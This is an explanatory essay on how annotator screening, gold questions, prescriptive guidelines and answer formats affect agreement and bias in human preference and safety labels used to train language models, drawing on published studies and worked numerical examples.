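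The same test can improve labels when its questions have correct answers. Suppose the 30% are guessing rather than applying different values, and so match the key half the time. A pass mark of four cuts their share to 8% and raises agreement from 0.66 to 0.77. A buyer with only the agreement figures couldn't tell whether the test had removed guessers or dissenters. Giving failed applicants the same questions again would help tell them apart, because people with settled views should repeat their answers more often than guessers, who would do so only about half the time.

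The key may also reflect a minority view. If the company had treated the second group's usual answers as correct, the first group would match the key with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.6. Only about 10% of applicants would pass, nearly all of them from the second group. The minority's answer would make up 60% of the labels, compared with 25% among all applicants. Agreement would fall to 0.52, because the second group is more divided than the applicants as a whole.

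This matters more in practice when groups differ more in how they judge the same items. Munir and colleagues cite a study in which changing the makeup of a panel changed 14% of decisions about whether comments were toxic.

### High agreement, uncertain accuracy

Most of the applicants that Zhang and colleagues rejected had passed the attention check. Of the 138 who passed it, 112 made more than one mistake according to an answer key that the researchers had written themselves. Some of these mistakes were surely real, but whether a summary is coherent or captures the most important information is partly a matter of judgment.

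The remaining 26 workers could then rate 40 more summaries from 1 to 10 on how well each captured the important information. The researchers considered this the most subjective of the six questions. Twelve workers finished, or 6% of the original applicants. Their alpha was 0.396, about twice the 0.201 of three researchers who did the same task. Excluding one worker who had submitted most ratings in less time than it usually takes to read the article raised the alpha to 0.454.

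Eight of the twelve then completed a third task, comparing summaries with a reference summary. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.534, compared with 0.080 among 276 workers who had not taken the tests.

The researchers also compared the selected workers' median scores with those of a group of experts on 50 questions. The rank correlation was 0.03, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relationship. For GPT-4 it was 0.83. The 95% confidence interval for the workers ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so their agreement with the experts may have been poor or fairly good. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't guarantee correct labels.

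Some of the workers' scores are hard to explain as differences of taste. One reference summary reported that flooding had closed a main route in Oxford for the second time in a month, and a candidate summary said so in almost the same words. The experts gave the candidate 5 out of 5 for how much of the reference it contained, the selected workers gave it 2.5, and eight workers from CloudResearch, a company that helps researchers find reliable annotators, gave it 2. The two groups of workers' scores were also significantly correlated across the 50 questions. One possible explanation is that both groups misunderstood the task in the same way.

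These results come from a task on which experts could check the answers. They show that a company can select workers who agree with each other and still not know whether their labels are right. They don't show whether the selected workers shared any values.

### How AI developers choose annotators

Developers have long compared annotators with their own staff. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early project on training language models with preferences, the researchers labeled about 100 comparisons themselves and gave them to the data vendor Scale AI. They found quality control difficult because many comparisons had no clear correct answer and agreement was low. They also called it "perilous" to test a model with the same people whose labels had trained it, since the model could do well by pleasing those people even if their judgments missed what mattered.

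OpenAI set up a more formal selection process for InstructGPT, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes. It chose about 40 contractors from Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork, using four criteria:

- how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, including political and judgmental ones;
- how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings of model answers;
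- how well they wrote answers to sensitive requests;
- which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech about.

The researchers aimed for at least 75% agreement on the first two criteria and a writing score of 6 out of 7, but used their own judgment to make the final choice. The ranking cutoff was high, since researchers on an earlier summarization project agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

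OpenAI wanted annotators who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups, and it used the fourth criterion partly because it could not legally hire people by demographic group. The first criterion could work against this aim, because someone who noticed an insult that the researchers missed would lose marks. Munir and colleagues cite evidence that annotators are much more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group. However, the selection process did not clearly raise agreement. A separate group of labelers who took no test agreed with each other slightly more often than the selected ones did (77.3% compared with 72.6%).

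*Llama 2* (2023) describes four tests that Meta gave to people applying to be annotators. One covered grammar, reading and writing, and another asked applicants to write answers to at least six prompts. To pass the other two, applicants had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of questions about sensitive topics and rankings, and match team members' preferences about answer quality on more than 26 questions. Agreement among the people who passed would therefore partly reflect their agreement with Meta's staff.

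*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveys public documents about six families of AI models. It reports that in 2022 Anthropic mainly hired American workers with Mechanical Turk's "master" status and kept the most prolific, but did not filter them by agreement. Without that filter, Anthropic would have kept more dissenters, though it may also have kept more careless workers.

Much less is public about recent models. Chalkidis found no further information on how OpenAI chose annotators for GPT-4 and later models, and nothing on how Google screened or trained them for Gemini. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention only that outside platforms engage and manage the workers. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these companies now test annotators for attention, knowledge or agreement with the company's views.

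Other sources suggest that screening for agreement is common. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of reinforcement learning from human feedback, lists agreement with other annotators and with experts as standard criteria for selecting annotators. Applicants to annotate for *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, rated model answers for correctness, safety, fairness and language quality. The developers say their recruitment and training provided the basis for high agreement. Fairness and safety are more open to dispute than spelling, so applicants' scores on these criteria are harder to interpret.

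### Gold questions as a contract

An entry test shows how people work when they know they are being tested. Gold questions check whether they keep working that way, and are most effective if annotators can't tell them from ordinary items.

The bonus contract in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* relies on such questions, because the company can't see how much effort an annotator makes. One version of the contract uses the same model of effort as the earlier discussion of pay, with random guessing ($h = 0.5$). If $e$ is again effort and $q$ is the share of careful annotators who would choose answer A, then

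$$P(\text{choose A}) = eq + \frac{1 - e}{2}$$

The company estimates $e$ from the annotator's answers to $n$ gold questions and pays the bonus if the estimate is above a cutoff.

Adding more gold questions helps less than one might expect. If annotators' effort were fixed at a level above the cutoff, their chance of failing through bad luck would fall exponentially as $n$ grew. But annotators who know that the test is precise can relax until they are only just above the cutoff. Under the best contract that gets the effort the company wants, the chance of failing falls only in proportion to

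$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}$$

At that rate, going from 25 to 100 gold questions reduces the risk by a little more than half. The researchers recommend a few tens to a hundred.

They also recommend that gold questions look like the other items and have nearly certain answers. If careful annotators are evenly divided between two answers, an annotator has a 0.5 probability of choosing either one, regardless of effort, so neither gold questions nor output agreement can reward effort on such items.

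The problem is worse for people with minority views, because the model assumes that all careful annotators have the same $q$. Suppose the company believes careful annotators give the key's answer 90% of the time. Someone who guesses gives it 50% of the time. The second group in the pass-mark example gives it only 40% of the time, so the company's best estimate of their effort is zero, even if they read every word. If the company asked 20 such questions and dropped anyone who matched the key on fewer than 14, it would keep 99.8% of the first group and less than 1% of the second.

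To find questions with clear answers, the researchers suggest choosing the comparisons on which an existing reward model is most confident, then having experts check them. They tried this on six preference datasets. In most of them, the model matched the recorded preference in over 90% of the comparisons that ranked in the top tenth for confidence. But a reward model can also be confident because earlier screening removed the people who disagreed. A company that used its predictions without a careful check could end up testing new annotators on whether they share an earlier group's view.

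The researchers also ran an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific. Each received £1 for judging which answer was safer in nine comparisons, plus £0.50 for getting both gold questions right. For half the annotators, the gold questions looked like the other seven. For the rest, the same gold questions included an instruction to select a particular answer.

| Type of gold question | Accuracy on other questions if both gold answers were right | Accuracy on other questions if at least one was wrong |
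|---|---|---|
| Looked like other questions | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Included an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised questions separated good and bad annotators somewhat better, but with only 45 people in each version, the difference could be due to chance. Annotators who missed a disguised question were still right on four fifths of the others, so a company that deleted all their labels would mostly delete correct ones. The seven other questions had fairly clear answers, so the experiment doesn't show how gold questions affect labels on contested items.

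### Removing annotators and their labels

Companies can also filter annotators after the work is done. Zhang and colleagues did this with the 276 workers who had not taken their tests. They used MACE, a statistical method that estimates each worker's competence from the pattern of everyone's labels, and kept only workers above a chosen cutoff.

| Competence cutoff | Workers kept | Tasks with any labels left | Alpha |
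|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 30 of 30 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 19.2% | 30 of 30 | 0.380 |
| 0.6 | 15.9% | 27 of 30 | 0.472 |
| 0.7 | 7.6% | 18 of 30 | 0.754 |

Alpha rose from almost zero to a level many buyers would accept, but only after the researchers removed more than nine in ten workers, which left 12 tasks with no labels. At the strictest cutoff, an average of 1.2 workers remained per task, so alpha depended on few overlapping labels. For workers selected by MACE, the correlation with expert scores was 0.10, again with a very wide confidence interval. Many of the removed workers were probably careless, but some may have read carefully and held an unusual view.

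Munir and colleagues argue that companies can get high agreement scores only by removing annotators or labels that diverge. This is too strong, because attention checks can raise agreement by removing people who didn't read, and clear questions can raise it without removing anyone.

Projects can judge annotators by the reasons they give instead of by how often they agree with others. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators compared how AI agents handled sensitive information and explained every choice in writing. A language model flagged vague explanations, and people reviewed the annotators with the most flags. If the review confirmed that an annotator's work was poor, the project removed the annotator and all their labels. This process should keep dissenters who give specific reasons. However, it may remove people who judge well but write badly, and it may keep people who ask a chatbot for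 a convincing explanation.

In the entry exam for *Eye of Judgement* (2025), a project on evaluating Russian-language models, applicants gave written reasons for their scores. When a score differed from the reference answer, a supervisor read the applicant's comments to judge how serious the difference was. This let applicants defend an unusual answer, although the supervisor decided whether the defense was good enough.

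A company could also test its own screening by taking applicants who passed the attention check but failed the rest of the entry test, and paying a random sample of them to label a few hundred ordinary comparisons twice. If their labels were inconsistent and scattered, the test was probably removing poor work. If they consistently preferred different answers from the admitted annotators, it was probably removing a point of view. Kummerfeld suggests researchers could correct a biased sample on subjective tasks by giving some responses more weight, but this works only if screening has left enough people from each group.

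## How strict guidelines change disagreement

A company can raise agreement without removing any annotators by changing what it asks them to do. If it asks which of two answers they prefer, people with different tastes will often choose differently. If the instructions add that any answer that gives financial advice loses, the same people can all choose the same answer even though their tastes haven't changed.

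### Descriptive and prescriptive guidelines

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) distinguishes descriptive guidelines, which ask for annotators' own views, from prescriptive guidelines, which ask them to apply a view that someone else has written down. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive guidelines, while a social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

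Under prescriptive guidelines, disagreement is a problem to fix because either an annotator misapplied the rules or the rules are unclear or incomplete. Agreement is therefore a useful but noisy measure of quality. Under descriptive guidelines, two annotators can disagree because one made a mistake or because they hold different views, so kappa can show at most how subjective the question is.

Descriptive labeling also takes far more people. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing the spread of opinion on a single item requires dozens or even hundreds of annotators. They cite a study that collected toxicity ratings from 641 people, but for only 15 posts. A preference dataset with three to five labels per pair has too few to capture the spread of opinion on any one pair.

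Many datasets fall between the two approaches. In *Hate Speech Criteria*, Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022) found that most of the English hate speech datasets they examined exist to train yes-or-no classifiers, which need consistent labels. Yet many of the definitions left room for annotators' own views.

### Three sets of instructions for the same posts

To test how much guidelines matter, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and received detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition of hate speech.

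| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed rules | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Agreement of 74% with a kappa of 0.20 is only slightly better than chance, which alone would have produced about 67%. Chance agreement is this high because annotators gave the less common label only about a fifth of the time. The same calculation gives a similar split for the group with detailed rules. The rules therefore seem to have led annotators to pick out the same posts, without making them much stricter or more lenient overall.

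Members of the third group were supposed to apply criteria, but they agreed no more than people giving their own views, and they disagreed about much the same posts. Without detailed rules, the question's wording was apparently not enough to keep them from relying on personal judgment.

The researchers assigned annotators at random, so the result is strong evidence that detailed rules can produce agreement. The experiment also concerned a question of value, unlike most of those on pay and time limits. But it doesn't show that anyone's views converged. An annotator in the second group could find a post hateful and still label it "not hateful" because it didn't meet the criteria.

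The same figures could in principle arise if all annotators shared one view and detailed rules only reduced their mistakes, from about 15% of labels to 3%. Having annotators label the same items twice could test this, because people who made random mistakes 15% of the time would also contradict about a quarter of their own earlier labels.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from real differences between annotators, since random mistakes wouldn't follow demographic patterns. Röttger and colleagues cite studies in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and young adults and LGBTQ+ people were more likely to rate random comments as toxic.

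### What a rule settles

A stricter guideline can remove several kinds of disagreement at once. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish disagreements caused by misunderstanding the task, by ambiguous policy and by different values. They looked for all three in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. They fitted simple rules that predicted each annotator's labels from the content of the conversations, then compared these with rules fitted to experts' labels.

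Some annotators marked conversations as unsafe because the user said something harmful, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. A clearer instruction would fix this, and the resulting rise in agreement would be genuine.

Other annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts considered these replies safe, but the policy didn't say whether changing the subject was good enough. If the developer added a sentence saying that it was, agreement would rise here too, but this time the developer would be overruling a reasonable opinion about how a chatbot should behave. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity and differences in values are hard to separate, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values.

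The blunt and gentle answers from the discussion of bonuses show how far a rule can move the labels. Suppose 60% of annotators would prefer the blunt answer, but the guidelines say that gentle answers win. If annotators apply the rule 90% of the time and otherwise follow their own taste, the gentle answer gets

$$0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.94$$

of the labels. Agreement rises from 52% to 89%, and the majority preference is reversed. A reward model trained on these labels would learn a gap of about 2.8 in favor of the gentle answer, where the annotators' own choices would have taught it a gap of 0.4 in favor of the blunt one.

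If the rule had favored blunt answers instead, agreement would have been 92%. So a buyer who saw only the agreement figure would have little idea whether the rule matched or contradicted what most annotators thought.

Actual definitions of hate speech conflict in this way. Khurana and colleagues note that Belgian law can protect groups defined by language, while Dutch law does not. Annotators trained on one law could agree closely with each other but label an attack on speakers of a particular language differently from annotators trained on the other. Whoever writes the guidelines must also decide whether insults against a socially dominant group count as hate speech, and Khurana and colleagues offer three options: always, never or only under stricter conditions. Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, suggests that it is acceptable to hire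 annotators who don't share the experiences of the people targeted if the codebook is precise enough. That makes sense for applying the codebook, but it makes the choice of who writes the codebook more important.

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that annotators label the same objects differently when asked about facts than when asked whether the objects break a rule based on those facts. If a developer asks annotators whether an answer contains an insult and treats every "yes" as a policy violation, it may count some answers that the annotators would not have called violations.

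### The same label for different reasons

Annotators who agree under written rules may not have applied the same rule. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) gave two pairs of annotators 200 sentences from news articles and 12 criteria for deciding whether a sentence was subjective or objective. One pair labeled the sentences in the usual way. The other pair only recorded which criteria applied, and the researchers later converted these into labels.

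The second pair gave the same label to 151 sentences but cited different criteria for 66 of them (44%). With only two possible labels, some of these matches probably happened by chance.

The pair who labeled in the usual way reported relying more on their own judgment as the work went on and consulting the guidelines mainly for hard sentences. They may have absorbed the rules by then, but it is impossible to tell from their labels. Recording the criteria solves this problem, but it took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences instead of 60.

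This study shows that detailed rules don't guarantee near-unanimous agreement. Krippendorff's alpha for the labels was between 0.46 and 0.62, depending on the pair and the batch. The study had only four annotators, too few to explain why agreement was so much lower than in the hate speech experiment.

### Examples that annotators imitate

Guidelines usually include worked examples, and annotators may learn more from these than the guideline writers intended. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets used to test language understanding. In most of them, crowd workers wrote questions after reading instructions with a few sample questions. The researchers found the most common wording in each set of samples and searched for it in the workers' questions.

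On average, 73% of the samples in a dataset and about 61% of the items that workers produced shared one pattern. In one dataset, about 36% of the samples and about 59% of the workers' questions began with some version of "What is the name".

Some of this repetition could come from the task itself, because "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration. Parmar and colleagues therefore ran a test with ten graduate students, who wrote questions from instructions with or without examples. Of the questions about how long events last, 68% used "how long" when the instructions had examples and 38% when they didn't. Of the questions about which person or thing a text refers to, 32% asked for a name with examples and 8% without.

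Models trained on such data can learn the pattern instead of the task. When the researchers trained a smaller model only on items that followed the pattern, it scored an average of 55.9 on test items that also followed it and 42.2 on the rest. The gap was narrower for a larger model, which scored 54.5 and 50.0.

These workers wrote questions, so the study doesn't show whether people who compare chatbot answers also imitate examples. It seems likely, since an example comparison shows which answer won but can't rule out every wrong explanation of why. The instructions for the 14 datasets contained an average of about eight examples each. If a developer chose eight example comparisons without considering length, and longer answers won half the time overall, there would still be a 29% chance that the longer answer won at least six of the eight or the shorter answer did. Annotators could then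 all pick up a preference about length that isn't in the written rules.

Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each annotator different examples, chosen at random from a large pool. For preference labels, this would also let a developer check whether annotators who saw different examples chose differently.

### How clients' categories reach annotators

Written guidelines are only part of what annotators learn about a task. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two image-labeling companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. They also held 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers, some of whom worked at other companies.

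Instructions passed from the client through managers and team leaders to the annotators, and questions went back up the same chain. In Buenos Aires, an unsure annotator asked a reviewer, who could ask the team leader, then the quality department and finally the client. One reviewer recalled being certain of an interpretation until the client corrected it, and then concluding that the team had been wrong all along.

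When annotators at a company in Sofia marked the damaged areas of cars inconsistently, managers called them into the office for "alignment meetings". The founder described the aim as "the standardization of everyone's understanding". These meetings may mostly have cleared up confusion about where a scratch ends. But the company also sorted photographs of faces by sex, age and seven ethnic categories supplied by the client. The annotators considered this easy, and the project manager said nobody had asked a question about it. If someone did, the founder said, the company would ask the client and "usually obey everything that they say".

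Annotators also deferred to the client when they had no rules to follow. One potential client of the Buenos Aires company asked for a count of vehicles at a gas station and let the team choose the categories. The annotators worried about what the client expected, and a quality analyst explained, "We try to guess what the client would value the most." Asking annotators for their own preferences could have the same effect if they think the client has a right answer in mind.

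People at both companies, and managers interviewed elsewhere, defined quality as doing what the client expects. The study doesn't measure how often annotators agreed, and it covers image labeling, which differs from comparing chatbot answers. Several annotators in Sofia spoke limited English and gave simplified answers in interviews, so they may have had more doubts about the categories than they expressed. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), which reports later fieldwork at four sites, describes workers in Latin America who obeyed instructions and depended on insecure work. It also describes moments when workers questioned their instructions and supported each other.

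### What developers have asked annotators to do

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) compares how several AI developers instructed their annotators between 2019 and 2022. Anthropic's 2022 approach was the most open-ended. Its researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, though they discussed hard cases with the workers in an online channel.

In the same year, OpenAI asked annotators for InstructGPT to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". It gave them written instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The researchers said openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Coyne points out that, given only the general instruction, an annotator could still have wondered whether to apply company policy, community standards or personal judgment. The hate speech experiment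 suggests that when a question sounds prescriptive but comes with little detail, people use their own judgment and often disagree.

In 2022, Google DeepMind asked annotators whether a chatbot had broken specific rules, such as a ban on threatening statements or on financial advice. This was the most prescriptive of the three approaches, because an annotator who thinks a chatbot should give financial advice can still recognize when it has done so.

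More recently, developers have written long policies, called constitutions or model specs, that set out how their models should behave. These can still leave a lot open to interpretation. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of the principle that outputs should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". People can accept this principle and still disagree about which of two answers follows it better. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model applies such principles to compare answers in place of annotators. The choice of principles then matters even more, because no annotator reads the answers and has the chance to object.

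### Extensions, evidence or authorities

Whether agreement produced by rules is good depends on the annotators' role. Coyne describes three possible roles. Annotators can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They can provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority as representatives of the public, so that their choices give the developer a reason to act even if the developer disagrees.

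If the annotators' job is to apply the designers' judgment, agreement produced by rules is a success. The designers want the labels they would have chosen themselves, so they can reasonably give annotators detailed rules, correct them and drop those who keep labeling differently. The labels in the blunt-and-gentle example would be good, even though most annotators preferred the other answer.

When annotators judge a question of fact, the value of agreement produced by a rule depends on how accurate the rule is. Suppose five annotators independently judge whether a medication dose is correct, and each is right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 84% of the time, although any two of them agree on only 58% of cases. If all five instead follow a rule that is right 70% of the time, they always agree, but their majority is right only 70% of the time. A rule that is right 95% of the time would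 be more accurate than the independent majority. Agreement is 100% under either rule, so the developer can't use it to tell whether the rule is accurate.

If annotators are supposed to show what a community thinks or to decide on its behalf, rules that replace their views defeat the purpose. Coyne argues that developers shouldn't expect high agreement in these cases, or use it to check the labels, because the public is divided. Asking annotators for their own views doesn't give them authority unless they are a random or representative group and the developer is willing to be bound by their choices. Annotators chosen because they agree with company staff lack that authority, whatever the guidelines say.

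Research suggests that people who apply safety rules to AI-generated images can judge them differently from the public. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) compares raters who applied a policy with a demographically diverse group. The policy raters missed many images that the diverse group considered unsafe for showing bias, but fewer of the explicit or violent ones. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) reports a similar gap between diverse raters and experts on images reflecting societal bias, although the experts rejected some violent images that diverse raters accepted. Because the groups were also made up of different kinds of people, these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the rules.

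Coyne's three roles are useful but harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. Coyne classifies DeepMind's annotators as providing evidence, because they detected whether a chatbot had broken a rule. But somebody at DeepMind had to decide that financial advice was against the rules, so the annotators' labels were evidence of whether the chatbot followed the designers' own policy. Coyne argues that choosing the principles for constitutional AI extends the designers' judgment, and the same reasoning seems to apply to DeepMind's rules.

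Rules can also be compatible with public authority if the public writes them. Coyne discusses Collective Constitutional AI, a variation in which an outside group, chosen to be representative, selects the principles. People or models that then apply those principles consistently are extending the group's judgment, so their agreement is not a distortion. The group's disagreements should appear earlier, when it chooses the principles.

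Coyne recommends separating the different qualities of an answer and choosing the annotators' role for each. Designers could set the chatbot's tone, people with relevant knowledge could check medical facts, and a representative group could decide whether the chatbot should take sides on a political controversy. Asking only which answer is better combines all these judgments. If strict guidelines raise agreement on that question, they may have improved the factual judgments while overriding the political ones in the same labels.

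### Are the rules open to challenge?

The best defense of strict guidelines is that they make a value judgment visible. Röttger and colleagues argue that when annotators all apply one written view, people can read it, dispute it and hold its authors to account. If annotators follow their own views and the developer takes a majority vote, the data still contains a value judgment, but nobody has to write it down or defend it. Coyne adds that developers remain responsible when annotators only apply the developers' judgment. A company that says its model reflects the public's preferences, but trains it on labels that follow company rules, gives up this advantage and misleads people about who made the decisions.

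The defense works only if people outside the company can read the rules, and often they can't. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 natural language processing papers published between 2018 and 2025. Researchers had released the guidelines for only 34.1% of the tasks. For 18.7%, they had reported whether they trained the annotators. The true rates may be lower, because the search favored papers that emphasized human annotation. Companies also have less reason than academic researchers to share their methods. Facebook's 300-page guidelines for moderators, for example, reached the press in 2021 through a whistleblower.

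Publishing the guidelines would help, but they might not include much of what produced the agreement. For example, OpenAI answered its annotators' questions in a chat room, and managers in Sofia settled inconsistencies in meetings. Miceli and colleagues recommend that clients record their instructions and how they resolved ambiguities, and that the documentation state who settled disagreements. Outsiders could then see which disagreements annotators resolved among themselves and which the client decided for them.

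## Answer formats and suggested answers

Annotators can record only the disagreements that the answer options allow. Two people following the same guidelines can appear to agree or disagree depending on whether they may call a tie, rate each response separately or say they aren't sure. Some interfaces also suggest an answer, usually a label from an AI model that the annotator can accept or change.

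### Two opinions in four formats

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a wedding toast. Answer A is funny and answer B is sentimental. Ana likes both, and would privately give A 82 points out of 100 and B 78. Ben dislikes both, and would give A 40 and B 20. Each would call two answers "about the same" if their scores were within ten points, and would accept any answer with at least 50. On a five-point scale, each step covers 20 points.

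| Format | Ana's label | Ben's label | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | A | A | Yes |
| Choose the better answer or "about the same" | About the same | A | No |
| Rate each answer from 1 to 5 | A 5, B 4 | A 2, B 1 | No |
| Mark each answer as acceptable or not | Both acceptable | Neither acceptable | No |

All four records are accurate. Ana and Ben agree that A is better, but they disagree about how much better it is and whether either toast is fit to use. A developer who asks only which answer is better gets perfect agreement and doesn't learn that Ben would have rejected both toasts.

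### Ties and "not sure"

People often choose a tie when they are allowed to. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models, and 21.1% where the two models were closely matched. *TODO* (2024) finds ties in 29.4% of one released set of Arena conversations. Yet according to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), annotation guidelines typically did not allow ties.

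When the answer format doesn't allow ties, annotators with no preference still have to pick an answer. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) assumes that they pick at random, and argues that a reward model trained on their choices will misjudge how strong preferences are. Whether a forced choice also creates agreement depends on whether they actually pick at random.

Suppose that on every pair, 45% of annotators prefer the longer answer, 15% prefer the shorter one and 40% have no preference. The table shows what happens to their labels. Kappa is calculated on the screen position of the chosen answer, and the longer answer appears on the left side half the time.

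| What happens to the 40% with no preference | Observed agreement | Kappa | Score gap a reward model would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| They answer "about the same" | 0.39 | 0.07 | Depends on how training treats ties |
| They answer "about the same" and the developer deletes those labels | 0.63 | 0.25 | 1.1 |
| They have to choose, and pick at random | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| They have to choose, and pick the longer answer | 0.75 | 0.49 | 1.7 |

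If people pick at random, percentage agreement rises but kappa barely changes. If they all fall back on length, kappa rises from 0.07 to 0.49, even though 40% of them still have no preference. A forced choice can also create disagreement. Two annotators who both think the answers are equally good would always agree if they could mark a tie, but only half the time if they had to pick at random.

A tie option still doesn't distinguish between annotators who checked two medical answers and found them equally good and annotators who have no idea which is right. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) describes an interface that does. Annotators set one slider for how much they support an answer and another for how much they oppose it, and the two can't add up to more than 100%. The remainder counts as hesitation. A neutral annotator might enter 40% and 40%,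 leaving 20%, while an unsure one might enter 30% and 20%, leaving 50%. If they could only choose "A", "B" or "about the same", both would probably give the same label and so appear to agree.

A graded scale helps a developer tell strong preferences from weak ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on pairs that participants had called "much better" one way or the other, because people often reversed their "slightly better" choices. But annotators may differ in what they mean by "much", so extra grades can add disagreements about the scale itself.

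### The same students in two formats

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) compared single ratings with paired choices, using the same people and items for both. They took 720 items from Anthropic's public preference dataset, half from the "helpful" part and half from the "harmless" part. Each item was a conversation with two possible replies.

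Their annotators were 33 graduate students on a computer science course, who had an hour of training. The researchers asked them to judge "quality" but deliberately didn't define it. In the single format, students rated each reply on its own from 1 to 5. In the paired format, they chose A, B or neither, and said whether their choice was a little better or much better. The same two students judged each item in both formats, at different times and with the items reshuffled.

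To compare the formats, the researchers converted the ratings into preferences, with the higher-rated reply as the winner. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

| Measure | Single ratings | Paired choices |
|---|---|---|
| Both students had the same preference | 54% | 59% |
| Same preference, or at least one student had none | 86% | 81% |
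| Weighted kappa for preferences | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Weighted kappa for full scores | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Weighted kappa for full scores without the most disputed items | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Overall agreement was therefore about the same in both formats, which counts against the common belief that paired choices are more reliable. But the students mostly disagreed about different items in each format. The size of their disagreement on an item in one format had a correlation of only 0.2 with its size in the other. The lists of the most disputed items in each format, those on which the two students were at least three points apart, had an overlap of 0.25, where 1 would mean identical lists.

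Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the format than on the item. That may be too strong, because they didn't have the students repeat the same format. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 68% of their choices. If two annotators each did the same, independently of each other, only about 56% of their disagreements would recur even in an unchanged format. So part of the mismatch between the two lists probably comes from students changing their minds, and two students per item were too few to average this out.

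In the paired format, students preferred reply A 43% of the time and reply B 37% of the time, probably because the replies in position A were better rather than because students habitually chose whichever came first. The replies in position A also got slightly higher ratings when students saw them alone.

Dropping the most disputed items, about 13% of the total, raised weighted kappa for paired choices from 0.43 to 0.72. The researchers describe the result as high-quality data, but kappa was bound to rise because they chose which items to drop using the same disagreement that kappa measures. Paired scores ran from −2 ("A is much better") to +2 ("B is much better"), so a gap of three points means that the students chose opposite replies and at least one of them felt strongly. Any clash between the students' values was probably on these items.

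A further test suggests that some of the high agreement came from the selection of items. When the researchers added the students' converted single ratings to their paired choices, Krippendorff's alpha fell from 0.72 to 0.55 on the remaining items and rose from −0.69 to −0.11 on the disputed ones. Both figures moved toward the middle, as expected if chance had partly determined which items looked disputed.

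The students' grades didn't depend on how often they agreed, so they had less reason to conform than a vendor's annotators do. But 33 computer science students probably hold a narrower range of values than a chatbot's users, and people who label for a living might develop steadier habits.

### Ratings against pairs in other studies

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, converted people's ratings of single answers into preferences and found that these failed to match direct comparisons on 59% of 500 pairs. On 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners on only 14%. Different Mechanical Turk workers did the two tasks, so some of those reversals would have happened without any change of format.

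The evaluation format still affected which reward model looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings and another on paired choices, both collected from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a chatbot. When people compared the results in pairs, the reward model trained on pairs raised the chatbot's win rate by 11 points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5. When people rated answers singly, the gains were about 4 points for the model trained on pairs and 5 for the one trained on ratings. A developer who collects labels and tests models in the same format could therefore overestimate how much the training helped.

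Annotators don't always favor longer answers. In these data, the answers they preferred and the ones they rejected both averaged 49.5 words. The annotators could call a tie and the answers were short, so neither a forced choice nor the effort of reading pushed them toward a shortcut such as picking the longer answer.

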